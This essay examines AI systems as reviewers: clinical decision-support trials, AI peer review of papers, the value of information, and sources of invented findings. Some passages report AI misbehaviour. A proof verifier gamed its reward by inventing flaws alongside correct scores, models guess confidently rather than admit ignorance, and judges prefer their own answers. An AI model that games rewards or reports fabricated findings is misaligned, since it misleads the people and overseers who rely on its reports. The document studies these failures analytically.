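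It isn't clear that the AI was a better reader than the radiologists. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings, with the AI set to raise about as many false alarms as the radiologists. The AI flagged 1,156 of the cancers that screening had found, compared with the radiologists' 1,252, but it also flagged 117 of the cancers that emerged between screenings, compared with their 39. They flagged about the same number of cancers in total, but not the same ones. A second reader that makes different mistakes can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first.

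### A background check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Since 2025 Penda has used AI Consult, a reviewer based on GPT-4o that reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

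1. When the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews everything entered so far.
2. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
3. Green means no concerns and shows only a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore.
4. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though the decision remains theirs.

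Penda had tried two other kinds of check before this. From 2019 it used decision trees that gave clinicians reminders about some common conditions. Together with other improvements made at the same time, these raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the decision trees covered few of the situations clinicians faced. In 2024 Penda introduced a first version of AI Consult that reviewed a visit only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

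How well the new version worked depended heavily on when it interrupted. In early tests it gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that were real but not worth the time to fill, so Penda raised the threshold for a red warning. Penda also found that advice had to arrive before the clinician explained the plan to the patient, because taking the plan back afterward was awkward.

Penda tested the tool by giving it to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues then had 108 doctors assess the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Judging by these figures, clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in nearly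 half of visits.

At first, clinicians with the tool corrected only slightly more of the serious problems than those without it. Penda then coached them, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their responses to red warnings compared with their peers'. After this, the tool's effect grew. Red warnings remained common throughout, but the share of visits with one fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some of the errors.

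OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The assessors saw only the written records, so their ratings may reflect better notes as well as better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

### What happened to the patients

A separate trial of patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days to see whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms or had to go to hospital.

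Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of patients in the other group, but the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably have detected only a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains quite possible.

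Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. In at least 634 of those, the experts had called the advice safe and appropriate. The main problem was therefore that clinicians underused good advice, not that bad advice misled them. The trial added no coaching or incentives, unlike the earlier study. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in that study and may have kept some of what they learned.

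None of the 33 serious adverse events was attributed to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms and could also miss rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual heart sound in an infant and credits AI Consult with a diagnosis they "would have missed on any other day." A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A count of treatment failures over two weeks may not capture a benefit like that.

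### Second opinions in Nigeria

The Kenyan studies leave open how far better records mean better decisions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. A community health worker wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

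Across 660 visits, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the model had improved care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a necessary drug, but unhelpful tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

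Laboratory results were mixed too. The model's advice led the health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. The other was positive, and the health worker dropped it by mistake after receiving the model's advice to confirm the result before treatment.

The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the suggestions with the physician's own plan:

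| Effect on the plan | Share of suggestions | How often health workers followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 53% | 37% |
| Further from it | 35% | 34% |
| Unclear | 12% | 19% |

The health workers were therefore almost as likely to accept a change that took them further from the physician's plan as one that brought them closer. They rejected most suggestions, so they weren't simply deferring to the model, but they couldn't tell which ones to reject. Giving the model the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms improved its suggestions about tests, but solved only a small part of the problem.

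Academic physicians who read the written plans for 59 of the patients found that the share with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, while the physicians who had met those patients found no significant improvement. The academics had more training and may have been right, particularly about treating high blood pressure. But the physicians who had examined the patients may have known which treatment was likely to work. Either way, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the ratings in Kenya, where the assessors also worked from records.

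The health workers in this study weren't treating the patients, and the physician's plan isn't always the best one. The researchers also didn't measure how well the model could diagnose on its own, so they can't say whether it was more capable than the health workers it advised.

### How the AI entered the decision

| Setting | When the AI took part | What it gave the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| American doctors | Whenever the doctor asked | A written answer |
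| Pakistani doctors | Before the doctor decided | Recommended diagnoses |
| Nigerian health workers | After a complete plan | About four suggested changes |
| Kenyan clinical officers | After each part of the record | A colour, a reason and an action |
| Swedish radiologists | Before and during the reading | A risk level and help with the scan |

Sánchez suggests that an AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a suspicious area of a scan, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the difference in results between the Swedish trial and the trials with written cases. It doesn't fully explain the result in Kenya, where clinicians often failed to act on advice that experts considered good.

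The Swedish AI also influenced the result by selecting which scans a second radiologist would read. Even without the AI's advice, focusing radiologists' attention on the riskiest scans might have found more cancers. The trial didn't separate this effect from that of the decision support. Comparing the trials can't show which arrangement is best either, because they also differ in the task, the AI, the clinicians' training and the measure of success.

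In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a setup in which two radiologists read each scan and the AI served as an independent third reader. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. Because radiologists don't see the AI's result while reading, they can't be falsely reassured when it misses a cancer, though its false alarms still take up discussion time.

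## AI reviews of research papers

In peer review, specialists comment on a paper before publication and usually advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. A biopsy or later diagnosis can show whether a radiologist read a mammogram correctly, but reviews seldom get such a test, so researchers often compare them by asking which looks more useful. Readers now often prefer AI reviews to human ones, but AI reviewers missed 36% of planted errors in one test and 88% in another.

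In these studies, a "stronger" reviewer is only one that writes better reviews by the measure the study uses. The studies don't compare how well each reviewer could do the research.

### Claude and the paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared an AI with human reviewers working under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from Harvard's rapidPeer service, which pays experts well to read academics' drafts in full and suggest improvements before journal submission. The study used all 124 eligible drafts from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

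Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In one, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for an AI and searched the web an average of 12.4 times per review.

The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked as follows:

1. It read the draft and decided which of seven areas, such as methods or sources, applied to it.
2. It ranked the AI and human reviews overall, without the draft.
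3. It ranked them in each area that applied and scored each review from 0 to 10.
4. It made every comparison again with the reviews in the opposite order. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that the AI reviews beat the human experts' reviews by wide margins in every area. When GPT-5.5 could also read the full draft, it picked the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs blind and also preferred the AI review in most cases.

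AI judges can favour text by other AI models, or reward fluent reviews that have little to do with the paper. To guard against this, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the AI reviewer and tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the claims in each review against the draft. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

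These checks make it unlikely that style explains the whole result. They don't rule out a preference for reviews that make more points, since rewriting a review changes its wording but not how much it covers. The editors' judgments are the most independent evidence, but there are only 30 of them. The study also had no list of known errors, so it can't show how many each reviewer missed. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

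Two 2026 comparisons of AI and human reviews had different results. At *BMJ Open*, ChatGPT's comments on 119 manuscripts were less detailed and covered a narrower range of issues than those of the journal's human reviewers. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were by AI. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first study examined the content of the reviews and the second asked editors how good they were.

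### Errors planted in papers

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open models on 165 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and verified that a reviewer could detect them. In a typical example, a method is 2.5 times as fast as another in the abstract but 2.25 times as fast in the results.

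With an ordinary prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt also included an instruction to check numbers and claims against the results, tables and figures, the models found 22.2%.

| Model and prompt | Errors found, text only | Errors found, text and figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ordinary | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with checking | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, ordinary | 18% | 14% |
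| Pixtral-Large, with checking | 25% | 25% |

With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. Neither model noticed any case in which a paper reversed the direction of a trend.

Seeing the figures made the models miss more errors and give higher scores. Neither model reliably checked claims against the figures they described, although only nine errors required looking at a figure. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures the models hadn't seen, even though the instructions said to write "not assessable" in that case.

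The models' scores hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to clear rejections and 6.8 to clear acceptances, while both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group when they read only the text. Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor, with the reviews and the full paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. That rule presumably accepted nearly every paper, because the scores were so high.

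Replacing the authors' affiliations with prestigious or obscure institutions changed neither the scores nor the number of errors found. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) note in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that other studies have found that models favour prestigious institutions. Models that give almost every paper a 7 may also be too insensitive to show a bias in their scores.

Alharbi didn't have people look for the planted errors, so the audit can't show whether they would have done better. It also didn't count false findings, which the instruction to check may have increased too, as the fuller prompts in Jin and Chen's experiment did.

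Both models finished their training before September 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Some newer models are stricter than human reviewers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models released in 2026 review the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12% of the submissions, while 31% of the human reviews favoured acceptance. Alharbi's results are still good evidence that a plausible review can involve very little checking, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a current model would find.

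### One AI review for every paper

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, tried AI reviews on live submissions in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. GPT-5 examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing the review. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewers.

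Authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who made the decisions could answer a survey about both kinds of review. The table shows some of the differences in their average answers, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Aspect of the review | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
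| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI was better at finding technical errors but also made more of them, much as CriticGPT did with code. In written comments, they described equations and tables that the AI had misread. The organisers had seen the same problem in early tests, so they gave GPT-5 a text version of each paper as well as the PDF, but this didn't fully solve it. The most common complaint was that the AI misjudged a paper's novelty and importance. The AI was much more reliable with citations. Biswas and colleagues found one mistake among 1,356 citations in 100 reviews, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

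The survey drew 5,834 responses, but people chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than the other groups did, perhaps partly because the AI never recommended rejecting their papers.

Among reviewers and decision-makers, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so the pilot can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

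The team also planted 783 flaws in copies of 120 published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on problems with a paper's significance (45%), which fits the complaints in the survey. This test counted only how many of the planted flaws each method found, so it can't show whether the five stages also produced more false criticisms.

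### Giving the same paper the same score

A review's score is hard to use if it changes every time the model reads the paper. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports an October 2026 study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol was the steadiest, giving 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each did so for only a little over 30%.

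Ten identical scores is a demanding standard, because a model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would meet it for only about 57% of papers. The changes were also small, since all ten scores were within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers.

Human reviewers often disagree. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. This shows that a paper's rating depends heavily on who reviews it, though it doesn't show how often the same person would repeat a score.

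Ratings also depend heavily on the AI model. Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers, and the share rated at least a "weak accept" ranged from 7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before.

Even an update to the same model can change most of its verdicts. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. But the two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another set of 57. A conference that used a fixed cut-off score would therefore have to reset it for each new version, as Guo recommends.

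### What each measure can show

Readers' preferences show how useful a review seems to them, which affects whether they act on it. Preferences can't reveal an error that both the reader and the reviewer missed, and a convincing criticism may still be wrong. Opus 4.8, which won King and Worthington's comparison, reported no mathematical or technical errors in its reviews of the 24 machine-learning papers in Guo's study. The Gemini 4 models reported such errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews. Guo didn't establish how many of the reported errors were real, and the two studies gave Opus 4.8 different instructions. Still, readers may prefer a reviewer that rarely raises objections that could invalidate a paper.

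Researchers can plant errors and measure how many an AI reviewer catches, but this covers only the kinds of error they think to plant. In Mahmud's test, models missed real bugs more often than artificial ones. Researchers can also count how many of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers the AI finds, though this gives the AI no credit for real problems that the people missed. In a December 2026 study described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the combined reviews of eight models left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

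Repeating a review shows how much of its score is due to chance, but a reviewer can give consistent scores that don't reflect a paper's quality. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of Guo's 24 papers a 2 out of 4. On a set of earlier papers with known decisions, their ratings distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones no better than chance. The same models did better when Guo asked for each paper's percentile among all submissions, ranking a randomly chosen accepted paper above a rejected one 66% and 72% of the time.

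An AI reviewer can have a lower rate of false criticisms without making fewer of them. Guo used GPT-6.1 Sol to check reviews of 30 papers, and it found that the paper contradicted 8% of Opus 4.6's criticisms and 5% of Opus 5.5's. But Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 only 12, so an author would get roughly one false criticism per paper from either.

An AI reviewer can also have a low rate of bad criticisms because it makes few criticisms. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared their own AI reviewer with two others on 78 papers. Theirs had a precision of 95.5%, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for the others, but it averaged only 4.7 criticisms per paper, while they averaged 11.1 and 18.6. By these figures, it made about 4.5 good criticisms per paper, and the least precise reviewer made nearly 11, along with about eight bad ones.

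## Why capable reviewers make false findings, and why the findings are acted on

A reviewer's mistakes don't have to make a decision worse, because the decision-maker can ignore them. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information can't, on average, hurt a decision-maker who knows how reliable it is and weighs it correctly. If a reviewer does harm on average, at least one of those conditions has failed.

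### Why free information shouldn't hurt

Suppose a team has to choose an action *a*, such as accepting or rejecting an item. Let p(r) be the chance that a review gives the result *r*, and V(a | r) the expected value of the action once the team knows that result. Then

Σ p(r) · maxₐ V(a | r) ≥ maxₐ Σ p(r) · V(a | r).

The left side is the value of picking the best action after each result, and the right side is the value of picking one action in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because the team could always take that same action whatever the result.

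Reviewer Y in the earlier worked example caught 49 of the 50 faults in 1,000 items and rejected 285 correct items. If a missed fault does harm M and a false rejection does harm F, obeying all 334 rejections results in total harm of M + 285F, including the one fault Y missed. Overruling them all results in 50M, the same as having no review. A team that chooses the less harmful option is therefore never worse off than with no review, but a team that obeys Y out of habit can be far worse off.

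Good's theorem is about adding information, so it doesn't apply when a reviewer replaces an existing check. The American statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one check is at least as good as another for every decision-maker only if random changes to the first check's results could reproduce the second's error rates. Reviewer X caught 90% of faults and rejected 2% of correct items. Rejecting a random 29% of the items X accepted would match Y's false rejection rate of 30%, but would catch only 93% of faults, while Y caught 98%. Random changes to Y's verdicts couldn't match X either. Neither reviewer is better for every decision-maker, so the choice depends on M and F.

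### The eight cases side by side

A strict test of a stronger reviewer needs evidence that the reviewer is better at the task than the check it joins or replaces, and a comparison of the final decisions with and without the reviewer. The table uses the main experiment from each case, or two experiments where they belong together.

| Reviewer | More capable than | Compared with | Main error | How it entered the decision | Strict test? |
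|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Paid programmers, at finding bugs | Programmers alone | Reported bugs that didn't exist | Comments a rater could delete | In part |
| Twelve models reading circuits | Not measured | Simulation | Rejected correct circuits | No decision followed | No |
| gpt-oss-20b reading mathematics | Not measured | No review; self-review | Passed wrong answers | Objections the author could act on | No |
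| Judges of agents and citations | Older judges, in general ability | A rule; a lookup | Passed faults, or rejected correct work when given the policy | No decision followed | No |
| Fact-checking assistant | Raters (88% to 75%) | Raters alone | Misled raters when its judgment was wrong | Decided if confident, otherwise advised | Yes when deciding, no when advising |
| People judging GPT-4's answers | Nobody, since GPT-4 knew more | Accepting every answer | Accepted wrong answers | Made the final decision | No |
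| GPT-4 advising doctors | Doctors (92% to 74%) | Usual reference sources | Doctors using it scored far below GPT-4 alone | Advice on request | In part |
| Claude Opus 4.8 reading drafts | Paid experts, in blind comparisons of reviews | Experts' reviews | Missed faults not measured | No decision followed | No |

The fact-checking assistant is mixed evidence because it was less accurate than the raters on the uncertain sentences where it advised them. The doctors' trial is only partial evidence because GPT-4 didn't review their finished work.

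Xiang and colleagues' programming experiment is another fairly strict test. Claude solved more of the puzzles than Codex, and its reviews raised Codex's pass rate by 18 points. A stronger reviewer did not make decisions significantly worse overall in any of the tests that come close to the strict standard. The clearest harm came from reviewers that were weaker on the items in question, and from wrong advice considered on its own.

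### Which condition failed

curl's security team spent at least 30 hours on reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. CriticGPT's comments also took up raters' time, though less of it. A rater could delete an invented bug, but first had to work out that it was invented.

Most of the models did almost equally well on missed bugs in the circuits, so a team that tested only for those wouldn't know how reliable a rejection was. By contrast, readers of King and Worthington's comparison of draft reviews don't know how many faults the preferred review missed.

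Shah and colleagues' judges didn't know that the official record was incomplete. In Im's study, the policy document made GPT-5.6 Sol reject far more correct episodes, so measuring its reliability without the document would have given a badly wrong estimate of its reliability with the document.

People in the other cases had trouble judging how much to trust what the AI told them. Fact-checking raters relied too much on the assistant's reasoning, while doctors seem to have relied too little on GPT-4's. People who researched GPT-4's answers trusted them too much when they found nothing against them.

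The mathematics experiment came closest to meeting the conditions, except that it needed extra computation. The author ignored gpt-oss-20b's one false objection and became more accurate. But when Codex rewrote Claude's programs, no one could overrule it, and the pass rate fell.

Good's theorem also assumes that people know how reliable their information is. Someone who had learned how far to trust Wen and colleagues' models before they were trained on approval would have trusted them too much afterwards.

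### Where invented faults come from

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. The paper proves that this leads the model to make some false statements even if every statement in the text is true.

Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone mixes valid statements and plausible errors in equal numbers and uses the probabilities the model assigns to sort them. Then

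rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − miscalibration.

The last two terms are usually small, because a question like a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and only one right one, and because pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will write false ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

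The second stage, post-training, is supposed to correct this, but most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a model with confidence *p* expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9.

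The theory is about statements in general, but some tests of reviewers have the same flaw. Alharbi's audit and the planted-error test at AAAI-26 scored reviewers on the errors they found, with no penalty for false findings. Under that scoring, a reviewer scores best by reporting even doubtful suspicions.

Kalai and colleagues also describe mistakes caused by poor reasoning rather than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The error about the multiplier in Mahmud's test looks like this kind of mistake, since Verilog's width rules are public and a reviewer can apply them step by step. This may be why three models made far fewer false rejections when they traced the circuit before giving a verdict.

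*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score a confident made-up answer above an admission of ignorance. That would help explain why reviewers invent faults and why people act on them, since the same training makes the invented faults sound convincing.

Researchers disagree about whether confabulation is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid confabulation entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system wouldn't be much use as a reviewer.

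### Whether models that know more invent less

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of factual questions that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to measure both how much a model knows and how often it makes up answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, so a model can know a great deal and still have a high rate.

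The table combines figures from the 2025 paper with later ones from Artificial Analysis (2026), its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results. The last column is calculated from the other two. The two figures marked "about" in the middle columns are calculated from the net score that Artificial Analysis publishes, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

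| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers to all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
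| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Within each version, how much a model knows poorly predicts how often it makes up answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 knew the same amount, but GPT-5 guessed more. Fable 5.2 knows the most of any model tested, yet when it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

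In both pairs of successive models (Fable 5 and 5.1, and Argon and Carbon), the newer model knew more and also guessed more. But the differences between companies are much larger, which suggests that a developer's choices matter more than knowledge does. Even one setting can matter, as Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning and 4% at medium.

These hallucination rates are for recalling facts and may not carry over to reviewing, because a reviewer usually has the work in front of it and depends less on memory. Opus 5.5's rate is 50%, yet it rejected only 3.8% of the correct programs in the replication of Jin and Chen's experiment.

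### Right scores for invented reasons

Training a model specifically to review can also teach it to invent faults. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a model to check mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*).

Experts gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The model, called a verifier, listed the problems it found and gave its own score. As long as its answer was in the right format, its reward was

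1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This formula doesn't depend on the list of problems. If the experts scored a proof 0.5, the verifier could also give it 0.5, blame a gap that didn't exist and earn the full reward. Inventing a flaw in a complete proof would normally have lowered its reward, because the right score was 1. The loophole therefore applied to flawed proofs. Some of the circuit reviewers in Mahmud's test similarly got credit for catching faults when their verdicts were correct but their findings were false.

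DeepSeek's remedy was a second verifier that checked the first one's findings. Experts rated a set of the first verifier's analyses on whether the problems listed were real and justified the score the verifier gave. DeepSeek trained the second verifier to predict those ratings, then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating, so an analysis with an accurate score but a worthless list of problems now earned nothing.

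The second verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the first verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the second, so some of the increase may not reflect better analyses. Ratings by experts would have been better evidence.

Shao and colleagues also used the second verifier to label new proofs automatically. The first verifier examined each proof many times, and a problem it reported counted only if the second verifier confirmed it in most of several checks. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

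The method relies on a reported problem being easier to check than to find, which may depend on how the checker is trained. DeepSeek's second verifier was trained on experts' ratings of real and invented problems, while the copy of Claude that confirmed every finding in Song's small trial was only given a prompt.

### Blind spots that reviewers share

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the author. If an author gets 90 of 100 answers right and the reviewer approves all 100, the reviewer's verdicts are 90% accurate, but it catches none of the 10 errors. A decision-maker needs to know how often the reviewer is right when the author is wrong to weigh a review correctly.

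Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike as models improved. Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability.

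A newer experiment links the errors a model can't fix to those it can't recognise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant small errors in good answers, such as swapping a cause and its effect. Gemini 3 Flash tried to repair each answer, once with feedback explaining the error and once without. It then judged pairs of repairs made by a smaller model, where only one had fixed the error.

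Gemini picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the planted error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. So it could usually recognize the better answer even when it had failed to fix the error itself.

A stronger judge didn't necessarily help. On pairs where Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback to fix the error, Flash itself picked the fixed answer 54.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it 54.6% of the time. Ties counted as mistakes, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judges tended to favour changes in style over corrections to content.

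Some errors are hard for any model to detect, which could produce the same pattern without a shared blind spot. The two Gemini models also come from the same company, so a judge from another company might have done better.

### Evidence that stronger models judge better

On average, stronger models are better judges. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five open-weight models answer questions about long passages and then choose between a right answer and a wrong one. The larger models answered more questions correctly, judged more accurately and changed their verdicts less often when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Sun and colleagues likewise found that models which solved more problems judged better, and Opus 5.5 also had a lower false rejection rate than Haiku 5.5.

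The exception was a strong model's own mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than another model's 73% of the time, but they were better only 66% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, its accuracy dropped sharply, to below that of two Llama models that were weaker overall. That comparison is slightly unfair to DeepSeek-V3, because each model was tested on its own mistakes and a strong model's mistakes are probably on harder questions.

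Part of the preference came from style. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. But when the judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own style, its preference for its own answer grew stronger. With the stylistic differences gone, the judge seemed to choose whichever answer it agreed with. Mahbub and Feng conclude that no one could remove this preference completely without separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct.

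A developer choosing between two judges should therefore usually pick the stronger one, but be more careful when it reviews its own work or that of a similar model.

### Extra checks that make people less careful

People act on false findings more readily when checking one takes as much knowledge as making the original decision. The Nigerian health workers, for example, could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones, while curl's maintainers know the code well enough to dismiss an AI reviewer's mistaken comments on a proposed change.

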